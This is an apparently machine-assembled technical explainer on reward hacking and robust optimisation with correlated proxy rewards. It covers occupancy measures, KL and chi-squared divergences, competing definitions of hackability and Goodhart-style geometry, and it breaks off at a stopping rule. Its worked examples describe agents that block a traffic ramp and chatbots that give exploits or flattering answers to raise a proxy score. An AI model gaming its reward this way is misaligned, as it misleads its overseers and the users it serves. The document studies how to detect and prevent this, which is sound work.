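# Robust optimisation against reward hacking with correlated proxy rewards

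## Proxy rewards, true rewards and reference policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. A reward function scores the results of the program's actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Designers can seldom write everything they care about into a score, so they train on a proxy reward, a stand-in that is easier to measure or optimise. The true reward is the function that would express what the designers want, and the training process cannot observe it. Reward hacking, roughly, occurs when training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Robust optimisation, one family of countermeasures, treats the true reward as unknown and looks for behaviour that scores well under every reward function compatible with the evidence.

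*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a fixed model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. A learned program controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, using the position and speed of each one and of its nearest neighbors ahead and behind. The designers wanted short commutes, but they rewarded the average speed of all cars, which seems nearly equivalent. Programs built on small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the autonomous car on the ramp and leave it there. Highway traffic then flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

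In an invented example, eighteen cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge and everyone settles at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the first ramp car stops and blocks the second, and the other eighteen speed up to 30 because nobody is merging, the average is 27. The proxy, average speed, is higher in the second case, even though the two ramp cars never finish their commutes.

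Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), using the same simulator in *Correlated Proxies*, argued that average speed was a reasonable proxy, given the driving a designer would have had in mind. They compared the trained program with a reference policy (their term is "base policy"), a known way of behaving that serves as the baseline and often as the starting point of training. In the traffic case, the reference policy is a network that imitates the human-driver model. Under that kind of driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The proxy fails on behavior that the reference policy almost never produces, such as stopping on a ramp forever.

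The correlation between proxy and true reward depends on the distribution of behavior it is measured on, so the choice of baseline matters. For this version of the traffic problem, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation, using their own programs at two points in training. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation on human-like driving instead, so the two results can both be correct.

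### States, policies and returns

A state $s$ is the situation at one time step, here the positions and speeds of the cars. An action $a$ is something the program can do in that situation, here an acceleration. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each available action in every state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state by its own rules, and the reward function $R$ assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a simple example. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy the thermostat might learn is to turn the heater on below the target and off above it.

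A policy earns rewards step after step, and the return adds them up. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and below 1. Step $t$, counting from 0, gets the weight $w_t=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and the return is

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{t\ge 0} w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that could happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of rewards, on the same scale as a single reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Laidlaw and colleagues used for traffic, the first hundred steps account for about 63 percent of the weight.

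The same weights give the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0} w_t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big)$$

Here $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability that the program is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$ when it follows policy $\pi$. The occupancy measure's values are never negative and sum to 1, so it is a probability distribution over state-action pairs.

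Now go back to the return and collect its terms by pair instead of by time step. Every visit to a given pair $(s,a)$ contributes the same reward $R(s,a)$, multiplied by the weight of the step on which the visit falls. Adding up those weights gives exactly $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. Hence

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure. It is therefore linear in the occupancy measure: if a driver tosses a coin at the start and follows one of two policies throughout, the resulting occupancy measure is the midpoint of the two, and so is the return. It is linear in the reward function too. The gap between a new policy and the reference policy comes out as

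$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)\,R(s,a)$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the occupancy measure of the reference policy. Even with $R$ unknown, this narrows the problem. Whatever the true reward turns out to be, it can separate the two policies only through the pairs on which they spend different amounts of time.

The occupancy measure, however, is not linear in the action probabilities, and small changes in these probabilities can add up. For example, suppose a car stops with probability 1 percent at each step and never starts again. While it is moving, its action probabilities differ by only one percentage point from those of a car that never stops, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it spends about half of its discounted time standing still.

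### How far a policy has moved

Comparing two occupancy measures calls for a yardstick, and the basic one is the density ratio:

$$L(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

This is how many times more often the new policy visits a pair than the reference policy does. For example, everything a ramp car can be doing can be grouped into two outcomes, moving and standing. If the reference policy spends 99 percent of its time moving and 1 percent standing, and the new policy spends half its time on each, the density ratio is 50 for standing and about 0.505 for moving. Its average under the reference policy is $0.01\times 50+0.99\times 0.505$, which is 1. The average is 1 for any two policies, as long as the reference policy sometimes visits everything the new one visits.

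That last condition is called coverage. If human drivers never stopped on the ramp, the ratio's denominator would be zero, and their data would contain no information about the value of stopping there.

Where coverage holds, the density ratio also translates averages from one policy to the other. Weighting each reward by $L$ and averaging over the reference policy's visits gives the return of the new policy:

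$$J(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[L(s,a)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) bases its method on this identity. Designers know about the proxy from the reference policy's behavior, but they want to make predictions about the new policy's behavior. The identity expresses both in terms of a single distribution.

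Often one wants a single number for the whole departure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short, is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log L(s,a)\big]$$

In the ramp example this is $0.5\log 50+0.5\log 0.505$, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, although people call it a distance. Swapping the two policies in the example gives about 0.64.

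The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the reference policy:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L(s,a)-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[L(s,a)\big]-1$$

In the example, the $\chi^2$ divergence is $0.01\times 49^2+0.99\times 0.495^2$, or about 24.3, and nearly all of it comes from the standing car. Multiplying out the square gives the second form of the definition, which shows how similarly the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences are defined. The KL divergence is the average of $\log L$ under the new policy, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $L$ under the same policy, minus 1.

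They part company when the new policy does something very rare under the reference policy, as a few variations on the ramp example show.

| Time standing, reference policy | Time standing, new policy | Density ratio on standing | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 2.76 | 249 |

Both divergences are tiny for the mild departure in the top row. The new policy is the same in the second and third rows, but the reference policy stands one-tenth as often in the third. This change increases the chi-squared divergence about tenfold and the KL divergence by a little over 1. The choice of divergence as a training penalty therefore also determines how heavily training penalizes the behavior that is rarest under the reference policy.

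### Training from human feedback

Chatbots are the best-known systems trained on a proxy. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of several responses is best and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy because it stands in for what people would prefer. At best, it is reliable only on text like the responses people judged. The reference policy is usually the fine-tuned model from the first step.

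The last step normally includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $r_\theta$ for the reward model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Lambert reports that most implementations still used this KL penalty as of 2026. Without enough restraint of this kind, a model can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters. In practice the training code estimates the divergence from sampled responses, by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of one in a million and the model in training gives it one in a thousand,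 the density ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm, which enters the penalty, is about 6.9.

This setting is simpler than traffic in that an episode is commonly treated as a single state and a single action, namely one prompt and one complete response, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The dataset supplies the prompts, so the policy has no influence on which states come up. The prompt's probability therefore cancels out of the density ratio, leaving only the ratio of the two response probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that comparing responses then gives the same divergence as comparing occupancy measures. This simplification doesn't apply to the ramp car, whose position at each step depends on its earlier actions, or to a language model that works through many steps with tools and gets unpredictable results back from them.

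### Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

Robust optimisation chooses a policy that does acceptably under every reward that the evidence leaves as a candidate for the true one. Suppose a designer has observed only ordinary traffic, where higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, and cannot tell which of the two should count. Blocking the ramp does very well on average speed but terribly on commute time. Merging politely does decently on both, so it is the robust choice, and the designer can make it without deciding which measure is right. The usual formal version is max-min optimisation, which scores each policy by its return under the least favorable reward in the uncertainty set (the rewards that could still be the true one) and picks the policy with the highest score. Liu and colleagues use a very large set, containing every reward function that has a given correlation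 with the proxy on the reference policy's behavior. A wide uncertainty set will include rewards that nobody holds, and guarding against those can mean giving up improvements in the true reward.

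## What it means for a proxy to be correlated with the true reward

Reward hacking roughly means that the proxy rises while the true reward falls, but a definition needs to be more precise. Suppose someone trains a policy on $-R$, the negative of the true reward $R$. The proxy goes up and the true reward goes down, yet few people would call this hacking, because $-R$ was never a sensible stand-in for $R$. Laidlaw and colleagues use this case to argue that a definition must separate reasonable proxies from functions with no useful relation to the goal. It must also set a threshold for the true reward, because people may disagree about whether a chatbot that gives mediocre answers has gone wrong, even though they would agree about one that produces nonsense.

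### The two definitions

Laidlaw and colleagues meet both demands by measuring everything against the reference policy. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward. Under their Definition 4.1, $\tilde R$ is an r-correlated proxy with respect to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if, for some $r>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\right)\left(\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right)\right]=r$$

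Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the reference policy's visits, so that $\sigma_R^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R))^2\big]$, and likewise for the proxy. The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the reference policy visits it. The function $-R$ has a correlation of −1 with $R$, so it does not count as a correlated proxy.

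Definition 4.2 supplies the threshold. Given an r-correlated proxy, reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde R$ has a lower true return than the reference policy, $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$. The proxy itself is hackable if this happens at the optimum:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\tilde R)$$

The arg max is the set of policies with the highest possible proxy return. A single bad policy in that set makes the proxy hackable, so a proxy can be hackable even if it scores an exploit the same as a good answer.

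The reference policy has a different justification in each definition. In the first, it represents the behavior designers have in mind when they write a reward function, or the behavior they collect data on when they learn one. In the second, it is the fallback that designers might as well have kept if optimising the proxy gives a worse result.

Correlation doesn't depend on units, so a designer can compare average speed in metres per second with commute time in minutes without first choosing how to convert one into the other. But Definition 4.1 requires only that the correlation be above zero, so a proxy with $r=0.001$ counts as reasonable along with one at $r=0.99$.

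### A proxy with a correlation of 0.92 that fails completely

A hypothetical chatbot can give a poor answer, a good answer or an exploit, which is a response that scores highly but helps nobody.

| Outcome | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0.495 | −1 | −1 |
| Good answer | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | −1 | 3 |

The reference policy's true return is $-0.495+0.495-0.01=-0.01$, and its proxy return is $-0.495+0.495+0.03=0.03$. To get the covariance, we multiply each outcome's deviations from these two averages, weight the product by the outcome's probability, and sum over outcomes. The poor and good answers together contribute 0.9897 and the exploit contributes $-0.0294$, so the covariance is 0.9603. The standard deviations are about 1.000 for the true reward and 1.039 for the proxy. Dividing the covariance by their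 product gives a correlation of $r\approx 0.92$.

The proxy is hackable even though it is r-correlated and, by most standards, excellent. The policy that always exploits has the highest proxy return, 3, but its true return is −1, compared with −0.01 for the reference policy.

As in the traffic case, the correlation changes with the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy exploits with probability $p$ and otherwise gives poor and good answers equally often. The covariance is then $(1-p)(1-3p)$. At $p=0.1$ the correlation is about 0.48, and at $p=1/3$ it is zero. If the reference policy never exploits, the correlation is 1, yet always exploiting still maximises the proxy. Definition 4.1 doesn't restrict the true reward for anything the reference policy never does. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their uncertainty set.

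### Proxies that can never mislead

An earlier definition asks for much more than correlation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi,R_1)<J(\pi',R_1)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R_2)>J(\pi',R_2)$$

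Otherwise the pair is unhackable, meaning that no step that raises the proxy return can lower the true return. This guarantee would be valuable because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

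This second result depends on the robot following a fixed plan. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Suppose one plan is to toss a coin each day and clean the attic only on heads, and another is to clean the kitchen every day. On average, the first plan scores 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0, but the first is worth 0.5 to the owner and the second is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this follows from a general result. Their Theorem 1 covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, in environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions (at least two). A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if they all earn the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies identically. The theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open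 set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. Containing an open set means, roughly, that around some policy in the set, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is also in the set.

The proof is easiest to follow if the agent may choose randomly between two policies at the start and then keep to its choice. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. In a mixture of these two policies, a larger share of the best one gives a higher return under both functions. For any other policy, one mixture matches its return under $R_1$ and one matches its return under $R_2$. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy under one function and a lower return under the other, which contradicts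 unhackability. So the two mixtures are the same for every policy, and the two functions rank policies identically. The proof for stationary policies takes more work, but it also relies on returns being linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair.

Narrowing the set to sensible policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for all policies within a fixed margin of the optimum, and for all nearly deterministic policies. Only much sparser sets, such as finite ones, can avoid it. They state in Theorem 2 that for any reward function and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is another non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie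 on one straight line. If they do, each reward function rises, falls or stays constant along the line, so two non-trivial functions can only rank the policies in the same order or in reverse order.

Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the result as requiring the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling, and reject this requirement as too restrictive. Their summary is a little loose, because equivalent reward functions can differ on individual state-action pairs as long as they rank the policies alike. Their objection still holds, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict". A complicated behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward is enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable, even if training on the proxy would never find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

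A small change to the chatbot example separates the two definitions. If the exploit's proxy score is lowered from 3 to 0 and nothing else changes, the correlation rises to about 0.995, and always giving good answers is the best policy on both the proxy and the true reward. Definition 4.2 therefore classes the proxy as not hackable. The proxy is still hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because it ranks some policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Always exploiting scores 0 on the proxy and −1 on the true reward, while giving good answers a fifth of the time and poor ones otherwise scores −0.6 on both.

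The stricter definition is useful even here, because real training runs seldom reach an optimum, and a proxy that is safe at the optimum may be unsafe before training gets there. Suppose training stops at a policy that gives good answers 30 percent of the time, poor answers 20 percent and exploits 50 percent. Its proxy return has risen from 0 to 0.1, while its true return has fallen from −0.01 to −0.4. This is reward hacking by the first half of Definition 4.2, though the proxy isn't hackable by the second half, which covers only optimal policies.

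*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues and describes it as the less strict of the two. This is right for hackability, because whenever a proxy is hackable under Definition 4.2, the reference policy and the optimal policy that makes it hackable form the kind of reversed pair that Skalse and colleagues look for, unless the reference policy already has the highest possible proxy return.

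### Proxies that are never far off

We can also define a good proxy by bounding its error. Laidlaw and colleagues trace this idea to research on robust decision-making, which assumes $|R(s,a)-\tilde R(s,a)|\le c$ for every state-action pair. A return is an average of rewards, so under this assumption a policy's true and proxy returns differ by at most $c$. The proxy return may be up to $c$ too high for the policy that maximises it and up to $c$ too low for the truly best policy, so the true return of the proxy-maximising policy is within $2c$ of the best possible.

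This guarantee needs no reference policy, but it is useful only if $c$ is small. In the chatbot example, the proxy is exactly right on poor and good answers and off by 4 on the exploit, so $c$ must be at least 4. The guarantee then allows a loss of 8, even though the true returns of all policies lie between −1 and 1. The guarantee is even less useful in the blocked on-ramp example, because the waiting cars' commute times grow without limit. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the fixed bound because, in many realistic cases, the proxy is very wrong in a few states and fine elsewhere.

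The bound also requires both rewards to be on the same scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the gap between proxy and true return changes with the proxy's units and with any constant added to the proxy, so comparing gaps across unrelated tasks means little without calibration.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the proxy greatly exceeding the true reward at some state-action pair. By this definition, the chatbot's proxy is hacked before anyone trains on it, even if no policy ever exploits the error. The definition identifies a flaw in the reward function, but whether that flaw does any harm depends on which state-action pairs the trained policy visits.

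### Hard cases for the threshold

A policy can meet the threshold even if many of its responses are exploits. Suppose the trained chatbot gives good answers half the time and produces exploits the other half. Its true return is 0, slightly above the reference policy's −0.01, so Definition 4.2 does not count this as reward hacking. Replacing nearly all the poor answers with exploits does not lower the true return, because both have the same true reward. Most observers would still want to know that half the responses are exploits, but the definition depends only on the true return, so they would have to inspect the policy's behavior separately.

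*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* instead compares successive training steps, and treats it as a warning sign when the proxy return rises while the true return falls. If the true return goes from 0 to 5 and then drops to 3 while the proxy keeps rising, the drop is a warning sign by this criterion, but it isn't hacking under Definition 4.2 because 3 is still better than the starting point. The paper acknowledges that its criterion is incomplete, because an exploit may be present from the beginning or may raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work, as when the chatbot replaces poor answers with exploits.

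If the reference policy is bad, a policy can perform badly and still not count as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues ran one of their tests in a simulated pandemic, where the program sets the level of lockdown. The reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used, and its true return is −12.26. A program trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65. A policy with a true return of −12 would beat the reference policy and so not count as reward hacking, even though far better policies exist.

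Raising the threshold to the best achievable return would cause the opposite problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a policy can fall short of the optimum and still do a lot of good. They put the line between beneficial and detrimental at the baseline value, which is the return if no agent is deployed. In the traffic example, this is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold because the reference policy imitates human drivers. For a chatbot, the two thresholds can differ. If the reference policy is already worse than having no chatbot, a slightly better policy is still harmful but passes Definition 4.2.

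Neither threshold measures how bad a failure is. A chatbot with a true return of −0.011 has hacked its reward, and so has one with −1. Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that knocks over a vase, which is detrimental but hardly a catastrophe. To express degree they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, which is the return of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. With $V^\varnothing$ for the baseline value, a return $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

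$$V\le \eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\varnothing$$

where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1. In their small grid-shaped test world the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. This scale could sit beside Definition 4.2, but using it would require an estimate of two further quantities.

A bad reference policy can also undermine Definition 4.1. If the chatbot's reference policy exploited half the time, the proxy's correlation with the true reward would be negative, so the proxy would no longer qualify as reasonable. Definition 4.2 then wouldn't apply, however badly training turned out.

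### Steps, trajectories and prompts

Definition 4.1 measures correlation over single steps. People usually care about whole trajectories, meaning complete runs from start to finish, and correlation over these can have the opposite sign. Suppose a driver can take route A or route B. Each route has an open stretch followed by a traffic jam, and the two parts count equally. The reference policy picks each route half the time.

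| | Open stretch: true | Open stretch: proxy | Jam: true | Jam: proxy | Whole trip: true | Whole trip: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Route B | 0.9 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The correlation is 0.98 over the four kinds of step, because both rewards are high on the open road and low in the jam. Over whole trips it is −1, because the driver can choose the route but can't avoid the jam, and the proxy reward is always higher on the worse route. Optimising the proxy means always taking route B, which lowers the average true reward per step from 0 to −0.1. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though the policy that hacks it takes no kind of step more than twice as often as the reference policy does.

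A chatbot that answers in a single step can have the same problem. The open stretch corresponds to an easy prompt, the jam to a hard one, and the routes to two ways of answering. Both rewards are higher on easy prompts, which raises the correlation to 0.98. But the policy doesn't choose its prompts, and on each prompt the proxy gives the worse answer a higher reward. A correlation pooled over many prompts can therefore be high whether or not the proxy favors the better answer to each prompt, which is the choice that training will change.

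A proxy can also be safe to optimise without being r-correlated with the true reward. Take a task of ten equally weighted steps in which the agent picks one of two doors at the first step and, if it picked correctly, reaches a prize at the last. The true reward is 1 for reaching the prize, the proxy reward is 1 for picking the right door, and both are 0 otherwise. Every policy has the same return under both rewards, so optimising the proxy is safe. But the two rewards never arrive on the same step. If the reference policy picks the right door half the time, the per-step correlation is about −0.05, and the proxy fails Definition 4.1. It still meets the much stricter standard of Skalse and colleagues, who would class the two reward functions as equivalent.

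### How a learned reward model comes to be correlated

A hand-written proxy is correlated with the true reward only if its designer judged ordinary behavior well. For a learned reward model, Laidlaw and colleagues derive the correlation from the model's accuracy. Their Lemma A.8 assumes that the average squared error over the reference policy's visits is small compared with the variance of the true reward:

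$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(R(s,a)-\tilde R(s,a))^2\big]\le\epsilon\,\sigma_R^2$$

The learned reward is then an r-correlated proxy with $r\ge 1-\epsilon$, if $\epsilon < 1$. For example, if the error is 20 percent of the variance, the correlation is at least 0.8.

The proof is short. The average squared error equals the variance of $R-\tilde R$ plus the square of the difference between the two averages. Dropping that square, which can't be negative, and expanding the variance gives

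$$\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R)\le\epsilon\,\sigma_R^2$$

Rearranging shows that twice the covariance is at least $(1-\epsilon)\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2$, which is at least $(1-\epsilon)(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2)$. Since $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2 \ge 2\sigma_R\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the covariance is at least $(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma_R\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Dividing by $\sigma_R\sigma_{\tilde R}$ shows that the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$, which completes the proof.

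The three-outcome chatbot's proxy is off by 4 on 1 percent of responses and exact on the rest, so the average squared error is $0.01\times 16=0.16$. The variance of the true reward is almost exactly 1, so the lemma guarantees a correlation of at least 0.84, and the actual correlation is 0.92. A reward model can therefore look accurate on its training distribution and still be hackable, because a large error on a rare response barely affects the average.

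To meet the assumption, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest fitting the reward model by least squares to true rewards on state-action pairs sampled from the reference policy. Training from human feedback differs from this in a few ways. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response scores best, so a reward model can predict the human judgments well and still have a large squared error across prompts. The judgments may also differ from the true reward, for instance if the judges favor confident answers over correct ones. The reward model is then correlated with what the judges approve of, and its correlation with the true reward also depends on how good their judgment is. If the responses they judged came from another model, a low error on those responses doesn't establish a low error on the reference policy's own.

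## Why correlation breaks down under optimisation

Outcomes that are rare under the reference policy hardly affect the correlation between a proxy and the true reward. Optimising the proxy can make those with high proxy rewards common, so whether optimisation helps or harms depends on their true rewards.

### Two cases with the same correlation

Suppose the proxy and true reward are jointly normal over the reference policy's outcomes, so that a scatter plot of the two is an elliptical cloud. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages and their correlation is $r$, outcomes that score $z$ on the proxy have an average true reward of $rz$. With $r=0.9$, selecting outcomes 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy therefore gains an average of 2.7 on the true reward. The standard deviation around that average is only $\sqrt{1-0.81}\approx 0.44$, so the chance that such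 an outcome has a lower true reward than the reference policy's average is about 3 in ten billion. Even $r=0.1$ gives an average gain of 0.3. In the normal case, any positive correlation is enough for stronger optimisation of the proxy to keep raising the average true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reaches a similar result by treating the proxy as the true reward plus independent normal noise. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the proxy's variance. With $r=0.9$, 81 percent of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward and 19 percent is noise, so the proxy overstates the improvement but the true reward keeps rising.

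Suppose the proxy is still normal, but the true reward equals the proxy only up to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and drops to −3 beyond that. Only 0.6 percent of outcomes lie above the cut-off, so the correlation is still about 0.90. But selecting outcomes 3 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy now gives a true reward of −3. The three-outcome chatbot, with its correlation of 0.92, fails for the same reason. Ordinary data may not reveal the problem, because more than half of all samples of 100 outcomes would contain none above the cut-off.

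*Chasing the Tail* (2025) applies this point to language models. It argues that training results depend on how accurate the proxy is among high-quality responses, and that overall error measures do not capture this.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A policy's occupancy measure can be written as a vector with one entry for each pair of state and action, so every policy corresponds to a point in space. In a finite environment, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Each corner corresponds to one of the finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

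A reward function is also a vector with one entry per pair, and the return is the dot product of the two vectors. The reward vector points in the direction in which the return increases fastest. Part of it may point out of the space in which the polytope lies, where no policy can go, so Karwowski and colleagues remove that part by projection before measuring the angle between two reward functions. The angle is zero exactly when the functions rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, a step in the proxy's direction also increases the true return, as long as the policy is not yet at a boundary.

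Suppose a chatbot can give an accurate answer, a flattering answer or nonsense. The true rewards for these answers are 3, 1 and −4, and the proxy rewards are 2, 3 and −5. The angle between the two reward functions is about 23 degrees. In a one-step problem like this, the cosine of the angle equals the correlation between the two rewards under a reference policy that picks all answers equally often. Here the correlation is 0.92. Training starts from that policy and changes it in the direction that increases expected proxy reward fastest.

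| Point on the path | Accurate | Flattering | Nonsense | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary | 7/15 | 8/15 | 0 | 2.53 | 1.93 |
| Proxy maximum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

At first, training mostly removes nonsense, which scores badly under both rewards. It reaches a boundary when the probability of nonsense falls to zero. From there, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace accurate answers with flattering ones, which lowers the true return. The two reward functions have not changed, and the angle between them is still 23 degrees, but they rank the remaining answers, accurate and flattering, in opposite order.

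In a larger environment, the path may turn at many boundaries. The true return can start to fall at a boundary only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the boundary. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, on the steepest path, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases. As training continues, the path therefore meets boundaries closer to perpendicular to the proxy, where a smaller disagreement between the rewards is enough to make the true return fall. To the extent that real training follows a similar path, this explains why proxies at a small angle to the true reward are safer and why heavy optimisation is riskier.

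To measure the fall, they rescale each reward so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true return reached at any level of optimisation, minus the true return when the proxy is fully optimised. In the chatbot example, the true return falls from 1.93 to 1 on a scale from −4 to 3, so the normalised drop height is about 0.13. The true return still ends up higher than it started, so this would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

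Karwowski and colleagues tested small grids, grids with a cliff to avoid, trees of choices, and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward dropped in 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs across all environments. Most drops were small, but they were larger for more distant proxies and for agents that gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference. This rate depends on the mix of random rewards, some of them nearly unrelated to the true reward, so it doesn't estimate how often carefully designed proxies fail.

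### Stopping before the fall

If a designer can bound the angle between the proxy and true reward by some $\theta$, the geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Write $\|\tilde R\|$ for the length of the projected proxy vector. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ whose next step satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\|\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|\tilde R\|$$

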